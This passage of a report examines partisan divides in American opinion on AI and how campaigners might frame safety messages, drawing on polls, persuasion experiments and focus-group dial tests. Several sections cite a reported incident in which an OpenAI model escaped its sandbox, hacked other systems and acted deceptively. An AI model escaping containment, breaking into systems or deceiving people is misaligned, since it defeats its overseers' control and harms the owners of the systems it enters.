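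| Trust in whoever governs | The party out of power has less confidence in regulation | Confidence in the government reversed after Trump took office | The parties also diverged on companies |
| Values | The parties differ steadily, mainly over what government should do | Local officials disagreed more about AI policy than about its effects | The parties switched places within two years |
| Age and AI use | Younger people and those used to the technology are more favourable, whatever their party | In 2018, adults under 38 and people with programming experience supported AI more | In September 2026, people under 30 were more worried about its pace than people over 60 |

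Stable differences between people explain a good deal about who supports AI at any one time. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those below $30,000. Programming experience mattered at least as much as party. After the researchers controlled for income, education, age and other characteristics, people with programming experience were about 0.3 standard deviations more supportive than people without it, and Democrats were 0.2 standard deviations more supportive than Republicans.

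Values probably explain some of the disagreement about remedies. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of policies on AI safety, fairness and unemployment. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which people's opinions on AI policy aligned with their existing political preferences. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicts that Republicans will oppose moderating AI content to reduce bias but be more open to moderation presented as safety. In Germany, where these questions are less partisan, it predicts broad support from Green voters and no systematic differences among supporters of the other parties.

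But the parties switched places too quickly for changes in values or incomes to explain it. The cause must be something that changed quickly, such as who governs, what people think of AI companies, or what party leaders say.

Trust in whoever governs doesn't by itself explain party differences over AI. Trump was also president in 2018, yet Democrats supported AI more than Republicans did. Few people then had reason to connect AI with the president. By 2026 Trump's embrace of the industry had made the connection hard to miss, but it is still unclear whether loyalty or trust changed people's minds.

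To help measure the role of trust, Pew could ask the same people whether they trust their state's government to regulate AI. If trust in whoever governs explains most of the party gap, Democrats in states run by Democrats should trust their state much more than the federal government, and Republicans in those states should trust it less than the federal government.

Republicans haven't adopted everything Trump says, either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* draws on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans about AI and its regulation. Trump voters who oppose accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible, may still accept his position on China.

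### An experiment that could decide

The experiment that would best separate loyalty from distrust would vary the message (danger or race), the speaker's party (Democratic, Republican or not stated) and the argument's strength (strong or weak). Combining these gives twelve versions, plus a group that gets no message. Before the main experiment, the researchers would have other people rate the arguments, as Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus did, to make sure that the strong ones are stronger.

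Republicans could find a Republican speaker more persuasive out of trust as well as party loyalty, but how they respond to strong and weak arguments helps to tell these apart. Someone who distrusts a Democratic speaker should discount claims that rest only on his word, but she can still recognize a good argument, especially if it rests on facts she can check. Someone who wants to avoid agreeing with Democrats has a motive to dismiss a strong argument as readily as a weak one.

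Here is how many Republicans might support a pause in AI development after hearing the danger claim, using invented numbers and a starting point of 44%:

| Speaker and argument | If only arguments matter | If trust in the speaker also matters | If people protect their identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican, strong | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Republican, weak | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| Democrat, strong | 50% | 47% | 43% |
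| Democrat, weak | 46% | 43% | 43% |

In the last two columns, the Republican speaker is more persuasive than the Democrat. If trust explains this result, a strong argument from the Democrat still does 4 points better than a weak one, but if people are protecting their identity, it does no better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small with a yes-or-no question, the researchers would need about 4,900 people in each of the four rows, or nearly 20,000 Republicans. They would need as many Democrats to test the other party, and even more people to test the race claim. Asking everyone's opinion a week or so beforehand could cut these numbers by more than half, because the researchers could then measure how much each person's opinion changed. Using many arguments would also show whether the result depends on a single unusually good or bad one.

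If Republicans suspected the Democrat of inventing his facts, their distrust could still look like party loyalty. To guard against this, the researchers could have a source that both parties trust confirm the facts, and they could vary when participants learn the speaker's party, as in Little and Nunnari's ballot experiments.

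## Who can carry a message across party lines?

A Republican might ignore a warning about AI from a Democratic senator and take the same warning seriously from a Republican one. She may think the Republican has better judgment, so that his warning is stronger evidence. Or she may feel that if he can say it, she can agree without her friends wondering whose side she is on. The first explanation is about trust and the second is about social cost. They often predict the same behaviour, because people mostly trust their own side, but they differ in these cases:

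| Case | If trust matters | If social cost matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Republican senator breaks with his party to warn about AI | Democrats may find him persuasive too | Only Republicans find him more persuasive than a Democrat |
| A neutral expert gives the warning | It works if people believe the expert | It works only if their party hasn't rejected the position |
| Some listeners care much more about their party than others | They respond alike if they trust the speaker equally | Those who care most respond most to a speaker from their party |
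| People learn that most of their party already agrees | It counts as a little extra evidence | It makes a large difference |

The top row follows from the fact that a warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's party. Such a warning can therefore be persuasive even if nobody is protecting an identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Democratic senator would warn about AI with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, because warnings suit his party. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A Republican senator whose president has called the danger a hoax would warn with probability 0.4 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't, a ratio of 4. Someone of either party who starts out 30% sure that the danger is real should move to about 39% after hearing the Democrat and 63% after hearing the Republican.

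### Politicians, experts and coalitions

The largest experiment on this question, reported in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022), was about COVID-19. In August 2020, the researchers surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read a plan for strict rules and an 18-month lockdown to keep cases down. Others read a plan for looser rules and a six-month lockdown to help the economy recover. The researchers randomly attributed each plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization.

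People supported a plan more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. The United States was not unusually divided. Plans from experts and coalitions had broader support than plans from one side's politicians, though the advantage was modest overall (a coefficient of 0.20, with support measured from −3 to 3) and larger in Sweden (0.37). A later survey of 2,463 of the American participants about sharing vaccines with other countries found the same pattern.

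Participants rated how much they liked and trusted each group before reading the plans. They felt warmly towards both experts and their own party's politicians, and those who felt warmer towards whoever proposed a plan supported it more. This fits the trust explanation. But a plan from experts also doesn't carry the other party's name, so people can support it without siding with that party. The researchers measured feelings but didn't vary them, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

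Experts can also take sides. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that American critical care doctors' beliefs about treatments varied with their political ideology, as laypeople's did. The divide was related to their preferred cable news but not to how much scientific research they saw. Neutral experts may be even harder to find on AI, where specialists disagree about the risk of catastrophe and many work for AI companies. Conservatives respond weakly to warnings from AI executives.

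### Does it help if the speaker is one of us?

Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether a conservative speaker could persuade conservatives to support a policy they would normally dislike, a 10% federal tax on meat to slow climate change. They measured participants' views about two weeks before the message and again afterwards.

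In their first study, 651 Americans read an identical message from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organization. Matching the organization to the reader's party had no detectable effect on whether people intended to persuade friends and family to support the tax. The researchers also expected a matching source to have the most effect on people who were strongly involved in their political identity. But among Republicans, those with low involvement responded better to the conservative organization than to the others, while the source made little difference to those with high involvement.

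The second study used 855 people, more vivid speakers and a measure of attitudes towards the tax. The message came from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company with no stated politics. Strong Democrats changed their attitudes more after hearing the professor than the others, while strong Republicans changed theirs less. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.10). Matching the radio host's politics to the listener's again made no detectable difference (0.01).

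Among Republicans, a speaker from the opposing side did some harm, but one from their own side brought no measurable benefit. If the same is true of messages about AI, removing an unwelcome messenger may matter more than finding a perfect one.

The researchers also asked how much "oneness" people felt with the speaker, for instance whether they would use "we" for themselves and him. In the second study, people who felt more oneness changed their attitudes more. Carpenter and Cruz think this feeling explains why matching can work. But they measured it after the message, so people may have felt closer to a speaker because he had persuaded them. Even with the conservative radio host, Democrats reported more oneness than Republicans did, perhaps because Republicans stop seeing a conservative as one of their own when he argues for a meat tax.

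Neither study gives much support to the prediction that the people most attached to their party respond most to its messengers. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers designed the studies to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed small ones. In the second study, the wording also varied slightly between speakers, which may explain some of the differences in results. Conservatives are also especially hard to persuade to support a meat tax.

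### When someone breaks with their party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used chatbots to separate the effect of a speaker's party from the effect of the speaker's opinion. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down a view on it and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. It broke partisan expectations when it disagreed as a member of the participant's party or agreed as a member of the other party.

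The comparison group talked to a chatbot that was a fellow partisan and agreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants had started out about 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them cut this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. Talking to a fellow partisan who disagreed cut it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them cooler towards their own. Participants also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points after talking to the opponent who agreed and by 4.6 points after talking to the fellow partisan who disagreed.

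The conversations did not detectably make people's own views more moderate or more extreme. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the other effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked to an ally who disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue.

An opponent who disagreed also seemed to reduce hostility by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suggest the chatbot's politeness may have been responsible.

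The results give little reason to hope that a Republican who warns about AI will convert other Republicans. When Kim and colleagues analyzed each party separately, the chatbot that disagreed as an ally had significant effects on Democrats but not on Republicans. However, participants had chosen issues they cared about and had just written down their views. Few people care as much about AI, so their opinions about it may be easier to change. An anonymous chatbot also lacks the standing of a leader such as Trump, who shifted Republicans' opinions in Barber and Pope's experiment. Participants liked being contradicted by an ally less than any other version of the conversation, and outside an experiment they could stop listening.

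### The Pope's words without his name

The Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, advertised a survey on AI with the finding that voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Respondents didn't know who had said what, so the survey didn't compare the men as messengers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the full brief on the survey, explain that they removed the names to avoid biasing people's reactions and showed the statements in random order.

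| Whose statement (name hidden) | What it said | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | 8% |
| Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% | 18% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35% | 21% |
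| Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a duty | 32% | 31% |

The figures for disagreement with the Pope and Hawley come from The Washington Stand. The survey compares statements, so it can't show whether the Pope is a good messenger. The statements also aren't well matched. The Pope's is about moral discernment, which is hard to oppose, and it includes no call for a slowdown or mention of catastrophe. Sacks's is a version of the race claim, but agreeing with it also means supporting deregulation and more construction, so someone who wants to stay ahead of China might still reject it.

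The institute had campaigned against preemption before the survey. Toscano and Stone acknowledge this and say they tried to write neutral questions. They also ran an experiment that randomly assigned a candidate's party and AI policy, then asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support that candidate. Trump voters liked Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters in the 17 states where he did best turned against Republicans who supported preemption.

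These answers suggest that a Republican candidate can favour some controls on AI without losing his voters. They don't show that he would change anyone's mind about AI, because the study measured support for the candidate. Toscano and Stone go too far when they conclude that no position favouring AI helps a politician, since they also report that Republicans in blue states preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption.

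It is unclear whether the Pope's name would help a message about AI cross party lines. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 42,300-word letter to Catholics on human dignity and technology. Vice President Vance, a Catholic, said it sounded "very profound", according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). But by September Vance was rejecting tighter controls on AI.

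Even a speaker from outside party politics can be seen as taking a side because of the people who appear with him. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the launch of Pope Leo's letter on AI, and Institute for Family Studies' *How Freaked Out Should Silicon Valley Be by Pope Leo* (2026) includes a commentary that places the Pope on "Team Anthropic". The letter never mentions Trump, but Institute for Family Studies' *How Pope Leo’s Call to Disarm AI Clashes With Trump’s Tech-First Agenda* (2026) presents the letter's recommendations as a direct contrast with his policies.

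### Misjudging one's own party

A person might also stay quiet, or talk herself out of a view, because she wrongly thinks her party is against it. In 2014, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, showed a panel of 1,056 Americans one of two plans for cutting carbon emissions. They told some people that Democrats in Congress had proposed the plan and Republicans opposed it, and told others the reverse. Participants rated their own support from −3 to 3 and guessed how the average Democrat and the average Republican felt:

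| Group and plan | Actual support | Guessed support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, on a Democratic plan | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Democrats, on a Republican plan | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Republicans, on a Republican plan | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Republicans, on a Democratic plan | −0.07 | −0.82 |

Members of both parties preferred their own side's plans, but much less strongly than participants thought. Republicans were nearly neutral about a Democratic plan, while participants guessed they were clearly opposed. Democrats mildly supported a Republican plan, while participants guessed they were neutral.

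People's support was also more closely related to what they thought their own party believed than to what they thought the other party believed. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that people follow their party partly because they expect everyone else in it to do so. Bob Inglis, the congressman who lost his seat over climate change, told the researchers about a talk he had given to Republicans in Utah. Nobody asked a question, but some audience members told him privately that something had to be done. He thought they were afraid that a loudmouth would attack anyone who spoke up.

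If this is right, telling people what their party actually thinks should weaken the pressure to conform. Van Boven and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Their statistical analysis also can't show that people's beliefs about their party's views shape their own, because a person who dislikes a plan may assume that her party dislikes it too.

A pollster would first have to ask Republicans how many others in their party worry about AI. If they guess too low, there are accurate poll figures to give them. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, and most Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. But fewer than half of those voters wanted a pause, so a campaigner couldn't truthfully say that most of them want AI to stop. Saying that most see a serious danger would stretch the meaning of "moderate".

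### What a coalition on AI could signal

When people with opposite biases agree, shared bias is a less likely explanation. A listener who thinks Bernie Sanders attacks every large company and Steve Bannon attacks anything that threatens his movement could still take their agreement about AI as a sign that something is wrong. A cross-party coalition also shows each party's supporters that someone on their side accepts the position.

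Not every coalition signals that the parties agree. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to COVID-19, draws on a theory that the public avoids polarizing only when leaders signal consensus. Sanders and Bannon don't lead the two parties, so seeing them together may suggest that the left and the nationalist right distrust technology companies, while each party's mainstream thinks something else. A joint statement by Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries would signal agreement between the parties much more clearly.

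A disliked member of a coalition can drive people away. Suppose 60% of Republicans support a rule when Republicans alone propose it, 40% when Democrats alone do, and 54% when both do. Support for the coalition's proposal is higher than the 50% average for the two single-party proposals, but lower than the 60% for the purely Republican one. The broader support for coalitions in the COVID-19 experiment is compatible with this pattern. Flores and colleagues also cite research on civil wars which found that endorsements from the other side's leaders reduced support for peace settlements.

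Whether a coalition helps therefore depends on whom people would otherwise hear from. Republicans hear calls for a slowdown mostly from Democrats and Sanders, so having Republicans join those calls would probably help. They already hear from their own leaders that the country must lead in AI, and adding prominent Democrats to that message might reduce support somewhat among Republicans while increasing it among Democrats.

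Researchers could test this by showing Republicans the same statement attributed to Bannon, Sanders, both or neither. If adding Sanders's name to Bannon's makes Republicans less likely to agree, without lowering their opinion of Bannon's judgment, social cost is the better explanation.

A coalition can also try to stay balanced as it grows. Members of Congress join the Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American advocacy group, in pairs of one Democrat and one Republican. Van Boven and colleagues describe how its volunteers thanked a Republican congressman for his service in Iraq before mentioning the climate, and he signed up. This is only one success, but pairing at least stops one party from filling the membership. Without a rule like this, the other party can welcome a lone dissenter mainly because he makes his own party look bad. Inglis suspected that Democrats liked him mainly because his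 defeat confirmed their low opinion of conservatives.

### Messengers for the race claim

Trump is the best-known messenger for the race claim, which probably makes him a bad one for Democrats. AI investors and executives have a different weakness, because they would gain from lighter rules whatever China was doing. Suppose an investor has a 90% chance of saying that slowing down will hand China the lead if that is true, and an 80% chance of saying it if it is false. Hearing him say it should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 30% to only about 33%. A safety campaigner whose job depends on the danger claim has the same weakness.

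A Democrat who has fought the technology companies and then says the country must not slow down on AI would be more informative. Jimmy Panetta, the California congressman, can speak to Democrats as a fellow Democrat, but those who learn that an industry-backed network helped his campaign may discount what he says. Candidates who received money from Public First have the same problem when they warn about AI.

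Correcting people's beliefs about what their party thinks looks less promising for the claim that the country must lead in AI. Only about a third of Democrats in Pew's June poll thought leading was highly important. If a Democrat already suspects that most of her party doesn't consider it a high priority, the figures would only confirm her belief and give her no new reason to change her mind.

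## What should a message say?

The most direct evidence about what a message should say comes from focus groups that the American consultancy Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. The firm says in its *Swing Voter Project* that its business is testing messages for companies and advocacy groups.

### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one case for safety rules worked with all of them. It went in this order:

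1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed-off test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
3. Future dangers, from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and from AI acting by itself.
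4. Six remedies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report worrying incidents, and they would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

In the first round, people supported the six remedies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaign for safety tests may therefore not need to claim that AI is dangerous.

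The first script tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious explains that the future dangers came across as conjecture and fearmongering, but it doesn't report what people thought of each man. Party loyalty probably doesn't fully explain the conservatives' reaction, because Musk is a leading Republican donor. They may have suspected the executives' motives, as David Sacks did, or wanted more than a forecast.

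For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They compared it to films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and no longer thought the future dangers implausible. Listeners still have to trust whoever reports a break-in, but not an executive's judgment about the future.

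Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to the specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Being specific may not be enough with every conservative audience. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials and found Republicans less supportive than Democrats even of policies on particular AI problems.

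The tests are a good source of ideas but weak evidence of effects. Focus groups are small, and these had no control group. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, how they scored each passage or who paid. The second script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the second round go better. An experiment that randomly included or left out the executives and the incident would show how much each mattered.

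Both rounds also took place before Trump called the danger a hoax in September. Conservatives who heard the same script in October might have recognised it as something their president had rejected.

### Matching the audience's values

Political campaigners usually argue from their own values, even when they want to persuade people who don't share them. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews the technique of arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. In surveys, liberals care more than conservatives about compassion and fairness, and conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. In one experiment, conservatives became more concerned about the environment after reading how dirty and disgusting pollution is than after reading about the harm it does. In another, liberals were more willing to fund the military when they read that it helps overcome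 inequality and discrimination than when they read about patriotism.

Later evidence is mixed. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) is one of the studies supporting the idea that patriotic language can win conservatives over to environmental causes. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate it, but in both of their studies appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives.

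*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) had better results with a much larger sample. It tested 17 ways of getting 31,324 Americans to act on climate change. A message asking people to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred raised Republicans' scores on a measure of financial support, which covered donations and willingness to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, by about 7 points out of 100. Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans. Among all participants, a patriotic message worked best at getting people to write to their representatives. The reported odds imply that the share who wrote rose from 41% to about 47%.

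The most consistently effective message in that study told people that collective action succeeds and that taking part feels good. It raised some kinds of support by up to 10 points, and it didn't depend on matching the audience's values. A similar message about AI may be worth trying, since people such as the Minnesota truck driver who worried about his job felt they had no control over what happened.

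Moral reframing may sometimes fail because campaigners misjudge their audience's values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked 3,455 people about their values in three experiments and found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Climate messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who assumes that every Republican wants to hear about purity or patriotism could therefore do worse than one who talks about protecting people from harm.

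Moral language can also make compromise harder. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* describes three experiments by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues on hiring algorithms and crime-surveillance software. Objections based on fairness, harm or liberty changed people's minds about as much as objections based on cost. But in the experiment that measured compromise, people who read the moral objections became less willing to compromise in a game and more willing to support a politician who refused to. That would be a problem for anyone trying to pass an AI law with votes from both parties.

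None of these techniques is likely to have a large effect. A pooled analysis of 76 American experiments on climate attitudes, with about 76,000 participants, found an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation and no reliable difference between types of message. The version of a message that works better on average can work worse in a particular case, so a campaigner should test a new script against a control group before paying to spread it.

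### Preparing people to listen

*Self-affirmation* is meant to make unwelcome information less threatening. Researchers ask people to write about something they value, such as their family or a skill, before they see the information. In theory, being reminded of their worth leaves people with less need to defend their party. Several small studies on political topics had promising results. But when eight research teams combined 11 experiments on political attitudes, false beliefs and hostility between parties, self-affirmation had almost no effect, even on the people it was expected to help most.

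The teams tested the technique on new questions and didn't exactly repeat the earlier experiments, so it may still work under some conditions. But it looks like a poor investment for a campaign, which would also have trouble getting voters to write an essay about their values before watching an ad.

Warning people in advance that someone will try to make a scientific question political looks more promising. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested this with 2,484 Americans and two energy technologies. One was fracking, and the other was carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that help turn sunlight into electricity. These are the shares who supported each technology after reading different material:

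| What people read | Fracking | Nanotubes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| A favourable scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| The finding, with a claim that politics colours the science | 4% | 17% |
| The same, after a warning to dismiss such claims | 95% | 95% |
| The same, followed by a correction instead | 20% | 32% |
| The same with a correction, after being told they would have to justify their opinion | 85% | 76% |

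The warning and the correction were nearly identical, so the very large difference in results came from their timing. The correction worked much better when people learned at the start that they would have to justify themselves. This fits Kunda's account of accuracy goals.

Campaigns should expect much smaller effects than these. Most participants knew almost nothing about either technology, and Bolsen and Druckman say their results may be close to the upper limit of what such messages can do. The warning also told people that a consensus of scientists favoured the technology, which gave them a reason to support it as well as a reason to ignore critics. In a later experiment, reported in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (2024), Chun, Durbin and colleagues found that advance warnings made people less likely to choose unreliable news but didn't protect them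 from misinformation they did read.

The best time to warn Republicans about claims that AI danger is a hoax has passed. They have already heard this from Trump, so a message now would be a correction. A warning may still come early enough on newer questions, such as whether companies should have to report incidents. A campaigner could say that politicians will probably try to make incident reporting a party issue, and ask people to judge it by what it would reveal.

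### Consensus and group symbols

Telling people that experts agree raises their estimate of how many do, but it has much less effect on their own beliefs. Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, consensus messages changed what people thought experts believed by about half a standard deviation, and their own beliefs by about an eighth of one.

The effect of a consensus message also depends on its subject. Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change* describes a message that first explained what a scientific consensus is and then said what most scientists think. It worked for genetically modified food but less well for climate change. *When experts matter*, which reports a Spanish survey of 5,087 people, finds that consensus messages made people more likely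 to believe that modified food is safe but had no effect on beliefs about vaccines.

Experts disagree about whether AI will probably cause a catastrophe, so a message claiming that they agree it will would be false. A campaigner could truthfully report the range of expert opinion, but nobody has shown that this persuades people the way reporting a consensus does. Campaigners can more easily use a publicly documented incident.

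Kahan advises keeping facts apart from the symbols of a political group. In his Zika study, the virus divided Americans only when they read about it alongside global warming or immigration. This supports the idea that such symbols divide people, but it doesn't show that removing them would bring people back together. Idaho legislators passed their bill unanimously after dropping its language about racial bias, which offers some hope that removing them can help, although that debate had barely begun.

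People outside the United States may be less likely to associate AI safety with a political party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and finds no relationship between political ideology and support for regulating AI. That result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a divide in one of them. Still, an American message designed to reassure conservatives might be the first to suggest to a German audience that AI safety belongs to a party.

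### Three replies to the race claim

Anyone who proposes limits on AI will hear that China won't accept them. These are the main ways to answer:

| Reply | Whom it may persuade | What it concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is no race, or it matters much less than people say | Those who already doubt the race claim, who are more often young or Democratic | Nothing |
| Safety is part of winning | Those who want the country to lead, including many Republicans | The country must lead |
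| Both sides should accept limits that each can verify | Those who fear that only America would hold back | Slowing down alone could help China |

No published experiment seems to compare the three, so the evidence for each comes from polls, focus groups and argument.

People who give the first reply can cite some good sources. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American officials to sacrifice regulation, and Transformer's history shows how executives promoted that talk, though neither point makes the race claim false. People who give this reply also contradict leaders of both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in AI, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China."

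People can want AI guardrails more than they want to beat China and still want both, so a poll that finds guardrails more popular doesn't show that people reject the race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one such poll, commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors and musicians with jobs at risk from AI. Telling people that the race is imaginary is also risky, because the next impressive Chinese model may seem to prove the campaigner wrong.

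The second reply has the most support in polls. AIPI polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach, which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Half of voters wanted America to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The poll presented caution as a defence against America's enemies, so it is better evidence that this wording is popular than that voters would accept a slowdown.

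This reply suits measures that protect a lead, such as guarding AI models against theft or restricting exports. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries. The reply is a poor fit for arguing for a pause, because every reminder of China is also a reason to develop AI faster.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that slowing down is worth it only if a catastrophe would be more than 10 times as bad as losing the lead. A listener who thinks it would be 12 times as bad narrowly favours slowing down. A speech on national security then persuades her that losing the lead would be 1.5 times as bad as she had thought. She now thinks a catastrophe would be only 8 times as bad as losing the lead, so she opposes slowing down. She may still support safety tests that take little time, so the speech could win a vote for testing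 but lose one for a pause.

The third reply most directly addresses the worry that only America would restrain itself. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These men were only a handful of people, and their support conflicts with polls in which most Republicans wanted America to make its own AI rules and didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep a bargain. But people who expect cheating may still accept an agreement if they believe America would detect it. A speaker who says "verified" therefore has to explain what inspectors would check and what would happen if China broke the rules.

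The second reply is probably the best of the three for a campaign that wants only testing and incident reports. A campaign that wants development to slow down needs the third, because it has to explain why the lead wouldn't pass to China.

### Advice for the other side

People who argue that the country must lead in AI can also lose an audience through exaggeration or insult. When Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script, listeners didn't believe many of its promises about health, long life, food and the economy. They also didn't see AI as solving its own energy problem or as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious was developing the case for safety, so it may not have written the strongest case for the other side, and the arguments it lists from the script don't include China. Still, the reaction suggests that advocates of speed shouldn't rely on extravagant promises.

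He would do better to admit the risks, because most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast. If he calls caution disloyal, he insults them along with the Democrats. He should also say what speed would cost. An honest version of his case might go like this:

> AI could do serious harm, and companies should fix dangerous faults before they release a model. But a six-month pause would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up, and we don't think it would make anyone much safer. We accept that moving faster means finding some problems later than we would like.

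A listener who disagrees with this can say which part she disputes, which she couldn't do if the message accused people like her of wanting China to win.

### Rewriting a message about AI testing

Here is an invented appeal of a kind that a Democratic campaign might send:

> Trump and his billionaire donors are letting Big Tech run wild. Even the industry's own bosses admit that AI could kill us all, but MAGA Republicans call it a hoax. Stop their racist algorithms and killer robots. Demand tough regulation now!

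A version without the group signals could read:

> This summer, an AI model made by OpenAI escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into other computer systems. The federal government has a programme for testing the most advanced models, but companies can refuse to take part. We want Congress to make the tests compulsory and require companies to report incidents like this summer's. Testing could delay some new models, and Chinese companies might gain a little time. We think those risks are worth taking to find dangerous faults before the public does.

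The rewrite leaves out Trump, his donors and MAGA because none of them is needed to argue for testing. A Republican who saw those names would know which side to take before she reached the proposal. The rewrite cites the hacking incident instead of the industry's bosses, whose warnings did not persuade the conservatives in the focus groups.

The message leaves out the line about racist algorithms because the proposed tests are for dangerous behaviour, and because talk of bias may itself signal a party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* predicts that Republicans will resist rules presented as bias reduction, based partly on their leaders' complaints that content moderation is biased against them. A campaign that was really about biased algorithms would have to keep the line, since removing it would hide the campaign's aim.

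The message replaces "tough regulation" with two specific duties, which conservatives in the focus groups found easier to accept. The sentence about the existing programme shows that testing isn't a radical idea. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump created the voluntary programme by executive order. Naming him might please Republicans, but it could put off Democrats, as AIPI's question about his administration's testing may have done. A version for Republicans alone could truthfully include his name.

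The last two sentences admit a cost that the original ignored. They also answer the race claim before an opponent raises it.

The campaign could check the result by showing it, unsigned, to people from both parties and asking which party wrote it. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, some partisan signals remain. The new version may raise less money, because anger at Trump motivates many Democrats. It will also stop being neutral as soon as one party's leaders adopt it and the other's attack it.

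### When framing becomes manipulation

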